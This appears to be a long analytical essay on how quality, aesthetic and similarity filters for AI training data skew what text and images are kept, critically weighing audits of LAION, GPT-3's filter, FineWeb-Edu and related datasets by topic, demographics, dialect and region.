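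Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The best strictness differed between tasks, but the strictest filter almost never gave the best result. OpenAI had filtered more strictly than Gao did at any level. This doesn't prove that GPT-3's filter was too strict, because OpenAI never released its data or models and Gao had to use a similar classifier.

Gao suggested that the fall was a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Pages with very high scores would increasingly have features that raise the classifier's score rather than real quality. But an imperfect score is not enough to explain the fall. In the simple model of taste and everything else, a stricter cut-off still raises the average quality of the kept pages, although by less than one would expect from the scores. For a language model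 to get worse, the link between score and quality must break down among the highest-scoring pages, or the corpus must lose something that average quality doesn't capture, such as variety.

Gao's other experiment supports the second explanation. As the filter became stricter, the share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of the documents, then dropped sharply. The share should have risen if the filter had been selecting good writing in general. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier. Both kinds of text became scarcer before the model's scores fell on a related test.

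Later work suggests that the best cut-off depends on how much computing power goes into training. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the researchers kept 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a cleaned web dataset. The best choice was 3% for small training runs, 10% for runs of around 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations and 30% beyond 10<sup>23</sup>. They summarised the trend for *C* operations as

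best percentage to keep = 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.25</sup>

For Beam, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the formula gives 53%. The classifier described in *Beam Model Technical Report* kept 45% of the tokens that reached it. The close match may be a coincidence, since the formula comes from a different filter and smaller runs. The formula also assumes that developers enlarge the model and the dataset in the most efficient proportion. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best cut-off loosened much more slowly.

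The formula would reach 100%, making this filter pointless, at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is far below the 10<sup>30</sup> that Mohri and colleagues estimate for training on the whole of Common Crawl, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Mohri and colleagues started with the raw crawl, whereas this dataset had already been cleaned and deduplicated. The formula also comes with a warning that it may not hold as the percentage approaches 100.

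Selecting pages that resembled ten standard benchmarks also produced a version of Goodhart's law. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on those pages averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, higher than every rival. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2%, below the 46.3% of a model trained on DCLM's selection.

If developers loosen their cut-offs as training runs grow, the corpus will reflect the filter's preferences less strongly. In the two-group example, loosening the cut-off to keep 30% of the higher-scoring group instead of 3% reduces the ratio between the groups from 3.5 to 2.0.

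## What image filters leave out

At LAION's strictest cut-off, a score of 6.5, the aesthetic predictor keeps mostly landscapes, city streets and portraits. It drops almost all abstract art and nearly every museum object that isn't a flat picture. Taylor and colleagues found this by comparing the images that met the cut-off with the rest in each of three collections: LAION-Aesthetics itself, public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and WikiArt, a community-edited encyclopedia of art. Their counts give less support to their broader conclusions about gender and empire.

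### Captions in LAION-Aesthetics

Taylor and colleagues searched the dataset's captions for words that describe people. Raising the minimum score from 4.5 to 6.5 increased the share of captions mentioning women more than the share mentioning any other group, and lowered the share mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. It also raised the share mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and lowered the share mentioning Jews or Muslims.

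They chart the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each term but give a number only for "white" and "Latino", which both have a PMI of −0.95. They do not state the base of the logarithm. These two words were 39% as common in the top subset as in the whole dataset if the logarithm is natural, or 52% as common if it is base 2.

The raw counts vary enormously.

| Term, with its variants | Captions at 6.5 or above |
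|---|---|
| Woman | 15,706 |
| White | 9,617 |
| Gay | 102 |
| Latino | 26 |
| Lesbian | 20 |
| Transgender | 9 |
| Bisexual | 2 |
| Non-binary | 0 |

Women appear in about 2.5% of the top captions. Several of the other counts are too small to give a reliable PMI. Chance alone could easily turn a count of 9 into 5 or 15, and PMI is undefined for a count of zero because it requires taking a logarithm. Still, a model fine-tuned on this subset would be trained on only nine captions containing the word "transgender" out of 625,000.

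Captions are also a poor guide to who is in a picture. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) searched a different image collection for a very similar list of words. They set aside "white" and "black" after finding that these mostly described clothing. The −0.95 for "white" is therefore probably poor evidence about white people. A search for "man" also matches "Spider-Man" and "men's watch". Shops and stock-photo sites supply many of the lower-scoring images, so product pictures may account for part of the low result for men. However, "women's shoes" would match the search for women in the same way.

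People also tend to mention an identity only when they think it is unusual. Captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning Caucasian or European people, but Taylor and colleagues caution that captions seldom mention that someone is white. Similarly, a wedding photograph of a man and a woman is unlikely to have "heterosexual" in its caption, and many pictures of gay people aren't labelled as such. The audit therefore shows that the filter drops pictures labelled as LGBTQ+ at a higher rate, but this may not be true of pictures of LGBTQ+ people in general.

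The 25 most common source websites supplied 36% of the images scoring at least 4.5 and 52% of those scoring at least 6.5. Twelve of the top 25 at the higher threshold were not in the top 25 at the lower one. Most of these 12 were sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. The strictest subset therefore draws heavily on the work of people whose livelihoods image generators may threaten.

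### The Metropolitan Museum

Of the museum's 249,351 images, 177 scored at least 6.5 and 3,284 scored at least 6. The table shows ten of the 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | At least 6 | At least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 |
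| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

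Taylor and colleagues emphasise that no African, Egyptian or Islamic work scored 6.5 or higher. They take this as evidence of an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, western tastes. They also acknowledge that the predictor may simply give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures, and going by their own table, this seems to explain most of the gap.

European sculpture and decorative arts are the fairest comparison for departments that consist largely of objects. Only one of those 37,709 images scored 6.5 or higher. At that rate, the expected number among the 32,514 images from the African, Egyptian and Islamic departments is 0.9, so the actual count of zero is unremarkable. Islamic art reached a score of 6 more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts did. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, although a filter that favored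 the western canon should have scored it well.

Japanese prints are another difficulty for the imperial reading. Sixty of the 177 top images are Japanese woodblock prints, and two artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. Taylor and colleagues respond that western artists have been fascinated by "eastern" aesthetics for centuries. That may be true, but then both high and low scores for Asian art would fit a western gaze, so the scores can't test the imperial reading.

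The Asian Art department gives a better hint of a cultural preference. Exactly 60 of its images scored 6.5 or above, the same as the number of Japanese prints that did, so apparently no Chinese or Indian painting scored that high. Testing whether culture made the difference would require comparing similar works, such as Chinese and European landscape paintings, which the published counts by department don't allow.

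### Cortès and Picasso

Medium is much less of a problem in WikiArt because its 81,444 works are nearly all visual art by western artists, mostly from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Differences in their scores are therefore more likely to come from subject and style.

| | Works | Median score | At least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 (11.7%) |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 (4.9%) |
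| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 (97%) |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 (99%) |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, account for roughly one in six of the WikiArt images that reached 6.5, which may explain why cityscapes scored so well. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, only 3.9% of everyone else's cityscapes reached 6.5, about the same as for landscapes. The high scores may reflect something particular to these two painters, such as lamplight on wet streets, more than a general preference for cities.

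Styles follow the same pattern as subjects. Between 5% and 6% of Realist, Romantic and Impressionist works reached 6.5, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works and none of the 2,782 Abstract Expressionist ones. The high-scoring works show a recognisable scene or person, usually in a conventional style. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor could be described more accurately as a measure of photorealism. That description is too narrow, because Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median than Realist ones, Japanese woodblock prints don't look like photographs, and the museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings.

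How much art the filter removes depends heavily on the cut-off. At the minimum of 5 used for Stable Diffusion's first version, more than half of the works by Picasso, Dalí and Warhol would have passed, as would nearly half of the abstract paintings. More than half of the museum's African, Egyptian and Islamic images would have failed, along with more than half of its European sculpture and decorative arts. A cut-off of 6.5 removes almost all modern art, but it also removes almost all web images. Only one in 762 of Picasso's works reached 6.5, which is still about five times the rate for LAION's English-captioned images (0.03%).

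### Male gaze and imperial gaze

Taylor and colleagues also argue that the predictor reinforces the "male gaze", a term from art criticism for pictures of women made to please a viewer assumed to be a man. Their evidence is that the strict cut-off favours captions mentioning women, and that a man designed the predictor.

A caption count can't show how a woman is portrayed, because the pictures might be fashion shots, family portraits or paintings of queens. Only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, which suggests the predictor had not learned to reward pictures that display women's bodies. Taylor and colleagues sampled images at random from each score range. Of the 27 that scored at least 6.5, 20 showed landscapes or cities and only 7 showed people. People appeared in 20 of the 30 that scored from 5.5 to 6.5.

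None of this rules out a male gaze, because WikiArt's nudes are paintings, many of them modern, and the predictor may treat photographs of women differently. To test the claim, people would have to look at a large sample of high-scoring and low-scoring photographs and record how women and men appear in them. Captions mentioning women are more common among the highest-scoring images, but the reason is still unknown.

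The preference for recognisable scenes over abstract art is much better supported. It appears across thousands of images, including WikiArt works from broadly the same artistic tradition, and at score thresholds of both 6 and 6.5. The shift towards independent artists' websites is also well supported because it doesn't depend on interpreting captions. The claim of an imperial gaze is the weakest of the three main claims because medium explains most of the museum's pattern.

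### A filter that nobody rated for

The CLIP similarity filter checks how well a caption fits its picture and, unlike the aesthetic predictor, was trained without human ratings of pictures. LAION used this filter to build its main collection, requiring a similarity of at least 0.28 for English captions, so the aesthetic predictor scored only images that had already passed it.

Hong and colleagues audited this kind of filter on CommonPool, the raw collection of image-caption pairs behind the open benchmark DataComp. From a version with 12.8 million pairs, they kept the 30% with the highest similarity, as DataComp's developers had done. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the percentage of its pairs that the filter kept.

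CommonPool has no information about the people in its pictures, so Hong and colleagues had to impute it, or infer it from indirect signs. They used several methods:

- They searched all the captions for words describing gender, sexuality, race and religion.
- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis program. It found faces in about 18,000, and they used its guesses of gender and age for the 11,000 images with exactly one face.
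- They compared CLIP's embeddings of those faces with its embeddings of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race for a research database. Each face took the label most common among its closest matches.
- They estimated where material came from by detecting the language of captions and looking up the country of each website.

The caption search gave a result similar to Taylor and colleagues'. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. No rater had judged these images, so a filter can exclude LGBTQ+ content without biased ratings. LAION's predictor also works from CLIP embeddings, so some of the pattern in its results may come from CLIP rather than from the photographers and AI enthusiasts who rated its training pictures.

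Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Yet in the sample of single faces, women passed less often than men. The two comparisons are not equivalent, but they show that counting captions is a misleading way to count people.

### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the faces to illustrate what they call exclusion amplification, where a filter removes data at a higher rate from groups that were already under-represented. Before filtering, Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. Faces labelled male passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher, so the gap grew to 63.9% after filtering.

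These figures imply pass rates of about 29% for men and 25% for women. The arithmetic is

1.421 × (male pass rate / female pass rate) = 1.639

Women's share of the faces fell from 41% to 38%. This is a modest change for one filter, but it worsens an existing imbalance. The method based on CLIP embeddings gave a similar result. Of the faces it labelled male, 28% passed (847 of 3,070), compared with 25% of those it labelled female (608 of 2,444).

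The difference between male and female faces depended on age. Among the youngest people, female faces were both more common and more likely to pass than male ones. The reverse was true above about age 20, and the difference was large among people in their sixties.

Amplification did not occur for every group. White people made up 66.8% of the faces that the embedding method labelled by race, but their pass rate was the second lowest. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate and Black faces the highest, at 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. Hong and colleagues suspect that CLIP favours whatever was common in its own training data, which OpenAI has not released. The results for race don't fit this explanation well, although the labels may be unreliable. When the researchers tested the labelling method on people whose race was known, it was correct for 90.6% of them overall but for only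 65% of Latina women.

Pass rates differed most by language. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so other languages must have averaged about 20%, and English must have grown to about 57% of what remained. Spanish, Dutch, French and other western European languages had the next highest rates. This pattern is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Websites from non-western countries also had lower pass rates. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap was smaller and some non-western regions had high pass rates, so much of the geographical bias seems to come from language.

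The audit can't show that CLIP would reject the same picture if only the person's identity changed. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careless captions, and a similarity filter is supposed to remove images captioned that way. Stock-photo sites, which need accurate captions so that customers can find pictures, had a pass rate 20 points above any other category's. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the disparity matters whatever its cause, because a model learns from the data that remain.

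### Testing the predictor against other people

LAION's predictor learned from a narrow pool of raters, but their preferences might still match those of other people. Four small tests give very different answers. To make them comparable, a correlation *r* between scores and average ratings can be converted into the chance that the predictor and the raters prefer the same one of two random pictures. If both are roughly bell-shaped, that chance is

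1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Guessing would give 50%.

*EZCAM* (2026), a project on automated photography, reports the best result. Participants compared pairs drawn from 120 images, and the first version of the predictor agreed with 88% of their clear preferences (1,414 of 1,609). The test was easier because it left out unclear preferences, since the pairs that people can't choose between are also the hardest for a predictor.

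For *VIF-Bench* (2026), people rated the visual quality of 168 AI-generated images. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the scores from the predictor's first version and 0.50 with those from its second. This corresponds to agreeing on which of two images looks better for about 64% and 67% of pairs. GPT-5's ratings of the same images had a correlation of 0.68 with the second version's scores, so replacing human judges with a language model could make the predictor seem more accurate than it is.

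In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked crowdworkers how much they liked 20 pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores explained 24% of the variation in average liking, equivalent to ordering about 66% of pairs the same way as the crowdworkers. This estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only 20 pictures of one kind. The predictor gave every picture a score between 4.4 and 6.2, even those that people strongly liked or disliked. Least-squares fits typically bunch scores in this way.

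The worst result comes from Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026). Baidu collected 1,000 images in proportions meant to resemble real use, about half of them photographs and nearly a quarter illustrations or anime. People trained in art, design or photography, many at Chinese art schools, compared many pairs of these images and chose the more attractive one in each. The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the resulting ranks, which corresponds to about 60% agreement. Baidu found that the predictor overrated anime and casual snapshots.

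Baidu had an interest in this outcome because it was introducing its own aesthetic model, which scored 0.76. That model had an advantage because people had labelled its training data under the same kind of procedure. Baidu's annotators also had to pass a test of aesthetic sensitivity to take part. The low correlation shows that LAION's predictor disagrees with art-trained annotators, who may disagree with the public.

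The type of picture seems to matter more than the version of the predictor. The first version matched people's preferences on 88% of the clear choices in *EZCAM* but on only about 64% of pairs in *VIF-Bench*. None of these tests collected ratings from a broad sample of the public on a broad sample of web images, so how well the predictor represents wider taste is still unknown.

An aesthetic score could also correlate highly with human ratings and still miss a specific problem. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), researchers repeatedly edited AI-generated images of different countries and compared human ratings with an automatic aesthetic score, which may have come from a different predictor. The correlation was 0.78, but the score often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when people lowered their ratings to 1 because an image had lost its cultural authenticity.

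### How common the preference for realism is

The predictor's best-supported bias, a preference for recognisable scenes, is common among people too. In *Humans versus AI*, participants rated representational paintings as more beautiful than abstract ones. *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study in which people gave higher ratings to landscapes and to Baroque and Impressionist works, and lower ratings to Cubist and especially Surrealist ones. The predictor ranks WikiArt in a similar order, so photographers and AI enthusiasts could have produced this bias without having unusual taste.

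Other automatic scorers show the same bias. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences between images. It gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, which would have put them tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while AI-generated pictures that the model rates highly score between 10 and 15.

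An average preference can still describe individuals poorly. In the Parkinson's study, knowing who was rating a picture helped to predict the rating more than anything about the picture did. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, found that averaging does not remove differences between groups. They analysed ratings of photographs by 438 people and of artworks by 578 people, and split the raters by characteristics such as age, gender and education. Education separated people's ratings most, followed by experience with photography for the photographs and with art for the artworks. Tastes also varied more for artworks than for photographs. Photography enthusiasts rated most of the pictures that trained LAION's predictor, and they differ from the public in photography experience, one of the characteristics that separated ratings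 most.

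## What text filters leave out

Text filters drop writing on some subjects far more often than on others, and researchers have found smaller differences by the writer's location, occupation and dialect. Most of the evidence comes from three audits: one of American high-school newspapers, one of websites with an "about" page, and one of African American Language.

### High-school newspapers

High-school newspapers make a useful test because their writers are about the same age and do similar work, while the schools differ widely in wealth and location. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score each article from 0 to 1. On text it had not seen, the replica distinguished the examples of quality from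 ordinary web pages with 92% accuracy.

The scores varied widely. A question-and-answer profile of a graduating student scored 0.001, while a news story about Nike's campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. Under the formula OpenAI used for GPT-3, the profile would have had a 0.2% chance of being kept and the news story a 91% chance.

To find out which schools scored higher, the researchers matched 968 of the schools with official statistics and ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The table shows each feature's estimated effect on a school's average score, in points out of 100.

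| Difference between schools | Main regression | With students' race included |
|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 | −7.3 |
| 10 percentage points more local adults with degrees | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 10 percentage points more Asian students | | +0.8 |

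Most of these effects are small, but they add up. Suppose a public school in an entirely rural county has 500 students, and in its area 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000. Another, in an entirely urban county, has 2,000 students, and in its area 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000. The main regression predicts an average score 12.5 points higher for the urban school. Under OpenAI's formula, raising an article's score from 0.30 to 0.425 would double its chance of being kept, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

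However, these two schools are near opposite extremes, and all the features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any link with demographics is notable, because the filter's only input is the text.

It is also hard to tell which demographic feature matters. When the researchers added the county's 2016 Republican vote share, it had a strong negative effect, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so a regression can't reliably separate the two. The researchers left vote share out of their main regression because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to affect students' writing. When they added race instead, only the share of Asian students had a significant effect, not the share of Black students.

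### The effect of topic

An article's topic affected its score more than where its writer went to school. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues sorted the text into ten topics. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one entirely about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces about dances, Christmas and other holidays scored lowest.

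Style and length still mattered when topic was held constant. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. Topic, length and pronouns together explained 34% of the variation between pieces.

The regression on schools did not control for topic. Rural newspapers may score lower because their students write differently, or because they print more announcements and fewer pieces on national politics. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so controlling for topic could shrink the 12.5-point gap or leave it much the same.

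The preference for politics probably comes from the filter's examples of quality. A third of them came from OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. OpenWebText's most common sources are the BBC and the Guardian, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times, and 1% of its websites supply 75% of its documents. A student's article about a presidential election will share more words with these newspapers than a student's review of a local pizza restaurant will.

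### Facts, essays and prizes

A filter that recognised good writing in general should agree at least roughly with other ways of judging it. Gururangan and colleagues tried three.

A filter that counts words and word pairs gave almost the same distribution of scores to 9,900 articles from news sources with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from sources with a poor one. The samples were large enough to reveal even a small difference. The similarity is unsurprising because the filter has no way to check facts, and false stories can use the same vocabulary as true ones.

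They then used the filter to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question was a much better predictor of the filter's scores. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored higher than those on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

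Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored even lower than the amateur fiction in a collection of self-published books. Since the poetry and plays had also won the prize, their low scores clearly reflect genre rather than merit.

None of the three standards is neutral. The researchers note that 84% of Pulitzer winners since 1918 have been white and 84% men. But the filter's ratings didn't align with any of the three, so it can't be measuring a general quality that examiners, prize juries and fact-checkers all recognise.

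### Ten million websites

School newspapers are a tiny part of the web, whereas *AboutMe* covers 10.3 million websites. Li Lucy and colleagues collected sites that have a page describing their creator, and paired each description with a random page from the same site. They used the descriptions to work out the site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, what the person did, and which country the site was connected with. Their method found a country for 63% of the sites, and they estimate that it labelled 91% of sites correctly.

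The study ran ten filters over the random pages: five learned quality filters, one set of hand-written rules and four language detectors. It tested the learned quality filters in two ways, once keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and once removing only the lowest-scoring 10%. If topic made no difference, every figure in this table would be 10%.

| Examples of quality | Kept most often under the strict cut-off | Removed most often under the loose cut-off |
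|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning and repairs (22%) |

Topic also had the largest effects on these classifiers' scores in a regression that included continent, page length and whether the site belonged to an individual. Lucy and colleagues conclude that such filters select partly for subject matter rather than quality.

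A filter's choices depend on its scoring method as well as its training examples. The fifth learned filter, CCNet's, was also trained on Wikipedia but scores pages by how predictable their text is. Its ranking of topics correlated at only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's, and it behaved much more like a language detector. Two developers who both treat Wikipedia as the standard of good writing could therefore end up with quite different corpora.

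The filters' preferences for certain occupations mostly follow from their preferences for topics. The GPT-3-style filter's strict cut-off kept 38% of pages on news correspondents' sites and 37% on game developers' sites. Its loose cut-off removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. All five learned quality filters gave lower scores to pages connected with less prestigious occupations, though this effect was small, if statistically significant.

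Two results might surprise critics of these filters. First, all the filters favoured individuals over organisations. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can pay for professional writing and editing. The hand-written rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations have more shopping and product pages, but nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive. Second, a country's gross domestic product had no significant relationship with its sites' scores.

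Geography mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, removed pages connected with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages connected with Northern Europe. Part of this gap reflects subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring category about industrial equipment. But even after controlling for topic, all four detectors gave Asian sites the lowest scores of any continent. Some of the paragraphs that the detectors did not recognise as English were in English but contained unfamiliar names of people, products or places. Others were in another language, on pages that also had English text. A developer who requires a high English score can lose these pages before applying a quality filter.

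The audit probably understates this problem, because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that one of the detectors had rated as more likely English than not. They also tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine them. They did not study race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Many, but not all, African Americans speak it, as do some other people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how filters score this variety and White Mainstream English, their term for the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard.

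Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, on web pages from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection. Thirteen of the filters gave African American Language lower average scores than White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of quality, which is odd because the researchers describe Wikipedia as a typical source of White Mainstream English.

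The main weakness of the test is how the researchers identified the dialect. They couldn't read billions of pages, so they used a detector that an earlier team had built from Twitter posts to estimate the probability that a text is in African American Language. To check the detector, three native speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 texts it had picked out from C4. The table shows how many of these texts contained any recognisable feature of the dialect.

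| Detector's probability | Texts with features of the dialect |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often than right, and was least accurate at its highest confidence levels. Many of the texts it got wrong were lists of search terms or the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne. Even among the texts in C4 that contained features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

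Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on texts that the detector rated at 80% or higher. If the detector made similar mistakes on RedPajama-v2, more than two thirds of the supposed African American Language texts contained none. Some of the 13 filters may simply have given low scores to lists of keywords. The supposed African American Language texts were also about a third shorter on average than the White Mainstream English ones, and Lucy and colleagues found that most learned filters give longer pages higher scores.

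In a second test, which depended less on the detector, Deas and colleagues used the 16 filters to score hip-hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of real conversations. Eleven filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics and tweets, so the filters don't treat all uses of the dialect alike. But few such transcripts are available on the web, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

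A hand-written rule can also remove a disproportionate share of text in the dialect. C4 comes in versions filtered and not filtered by a list of "bad words". By the published counts, this filter removed 37% of the documents that the detector labelled as African American Language, compared with 8% of all documents. The three readers found more offensive or stereotyped texts among the removed documents than among those kept, although they rarely agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

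### A thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu

The detector labelled 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. Developers made FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb with an educational-value classifier, so the drop looks like a direct measure of what that classifier removes. The rounded percentages differ by a factor of 33, and the counts behind them by a factor of 31. This is a lift of about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for entertainment, one of the subjects the classifier cut most in the audit by Wettig and colleagues.

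The two percentages come from different procedures. Deas and colleagues searched all 1.8 billion documents in FineWeb-Edu and found 15,907. FineWeb was too big to search in full, so they searched a 250-gigabyte sample, 38 million of its 48.6 billion documents, and found 10,470. They give a 99% margin of error of 0.005 percentage points, so sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 28 to 39. They also picked whole files at random instead of individual documents, and documents in the same file may resemble one another.

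The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu datasets may come from different releases. FineWeb-Edu's 1.8 billion documents are 3.7% of the total listed for FineWeb, but the classifier kept 7.5% of the pages in Hugging Face's own test.

Errors by the detector matter more than either of these problems. The ratio would still be correct if the detector were wrong equally often in both datasets. But the educational-value classifier is very likely to reject lists of rappers' names, so many of the documents it removed may not have been in African American Language. The true ratio for the dialect could be well below 31, or above it if most of the labelled documents left in FineWeb-Edu are mistakes, such as linguistics articles that quote the dialect.

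Subject matter probably explains part of the drop too. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the C4 texts to a category of website, and most of those came from entertainment sites. A lift of 0.2 for entertainment would account for a fivefold drop. The remaining sixfold drop could come from the dialect, from song lyrics scoring lower than other entertainment pages, or from the detector's mistakes.

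There is good evidence that documents with this label almost vanish from FineWeb-Edu, but much weaker evidence about how much the classifier penalises the dialect itself. A fairer test would compare the classifier's scores for the same lesson written in both varieties by native speakers.

### Subject, region and politics

Other audits of educational-value filters have mostly looked at subject matter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Like Wettig and colleagues, they found that it favours certain subjects, including science.

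The same rubric can produce different preferences in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, had Gemma 3 score more than a million Romanian pages on FineWeb-Edu's scale, then trained a small classifier to imitate its scoring. Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English web text before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English one reduced it. The filtered Romanian text also had less science and technology, and more business and finance, than the filtered English text.

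It isn't clear why. A typical Romanian food page might be more instructive than an English one, or Gemma might score recipes higher than Llama, which rated pages for the English filter. The researchers also used different classifiers to identify topics in the two languages, which could itself create differences. In any case, filtering for "educational value" has no fixed effect on the mix of subjects, even when developers use the same scale.

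In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, by the region their web addresses suggested, which was possible for only 26% of the 30.9 billion documents. They then divided the text into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and customs. Every category had at least 50 documents from every part of the world, but the amounts differed by a factor of more than 100. The largest group, English text connected with Britain, had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa text connected with Malawi had 546.

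Britain probably comes first because its sites often use addresses ending in .uk, whereas American ones mostly use .com. An address is generally weak evidence of region. Even the region labels in which Al Ghussin and colleagues had most confidence matched the server's location only 22% of the time and the region declared on the page 41% of the time. The cultural labels are weaker still, matching the choice that two human readers had agreed on for only 22% of topics. Many regions also depend on very few websites. In about a third of the groups studied, a single site supplied more than half of the documents.

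This audit describes datasets that developers had already cleaned and doesn't compare them with the text before cleaning, so it can't show which gaps the filters caused. An audit can also find false gaps if its sample is too small. When the researchers used a smaller sample of the English text, whole categories seemed to be missing from the Caribbean, but those gaps disappeared when they used the full dataset.

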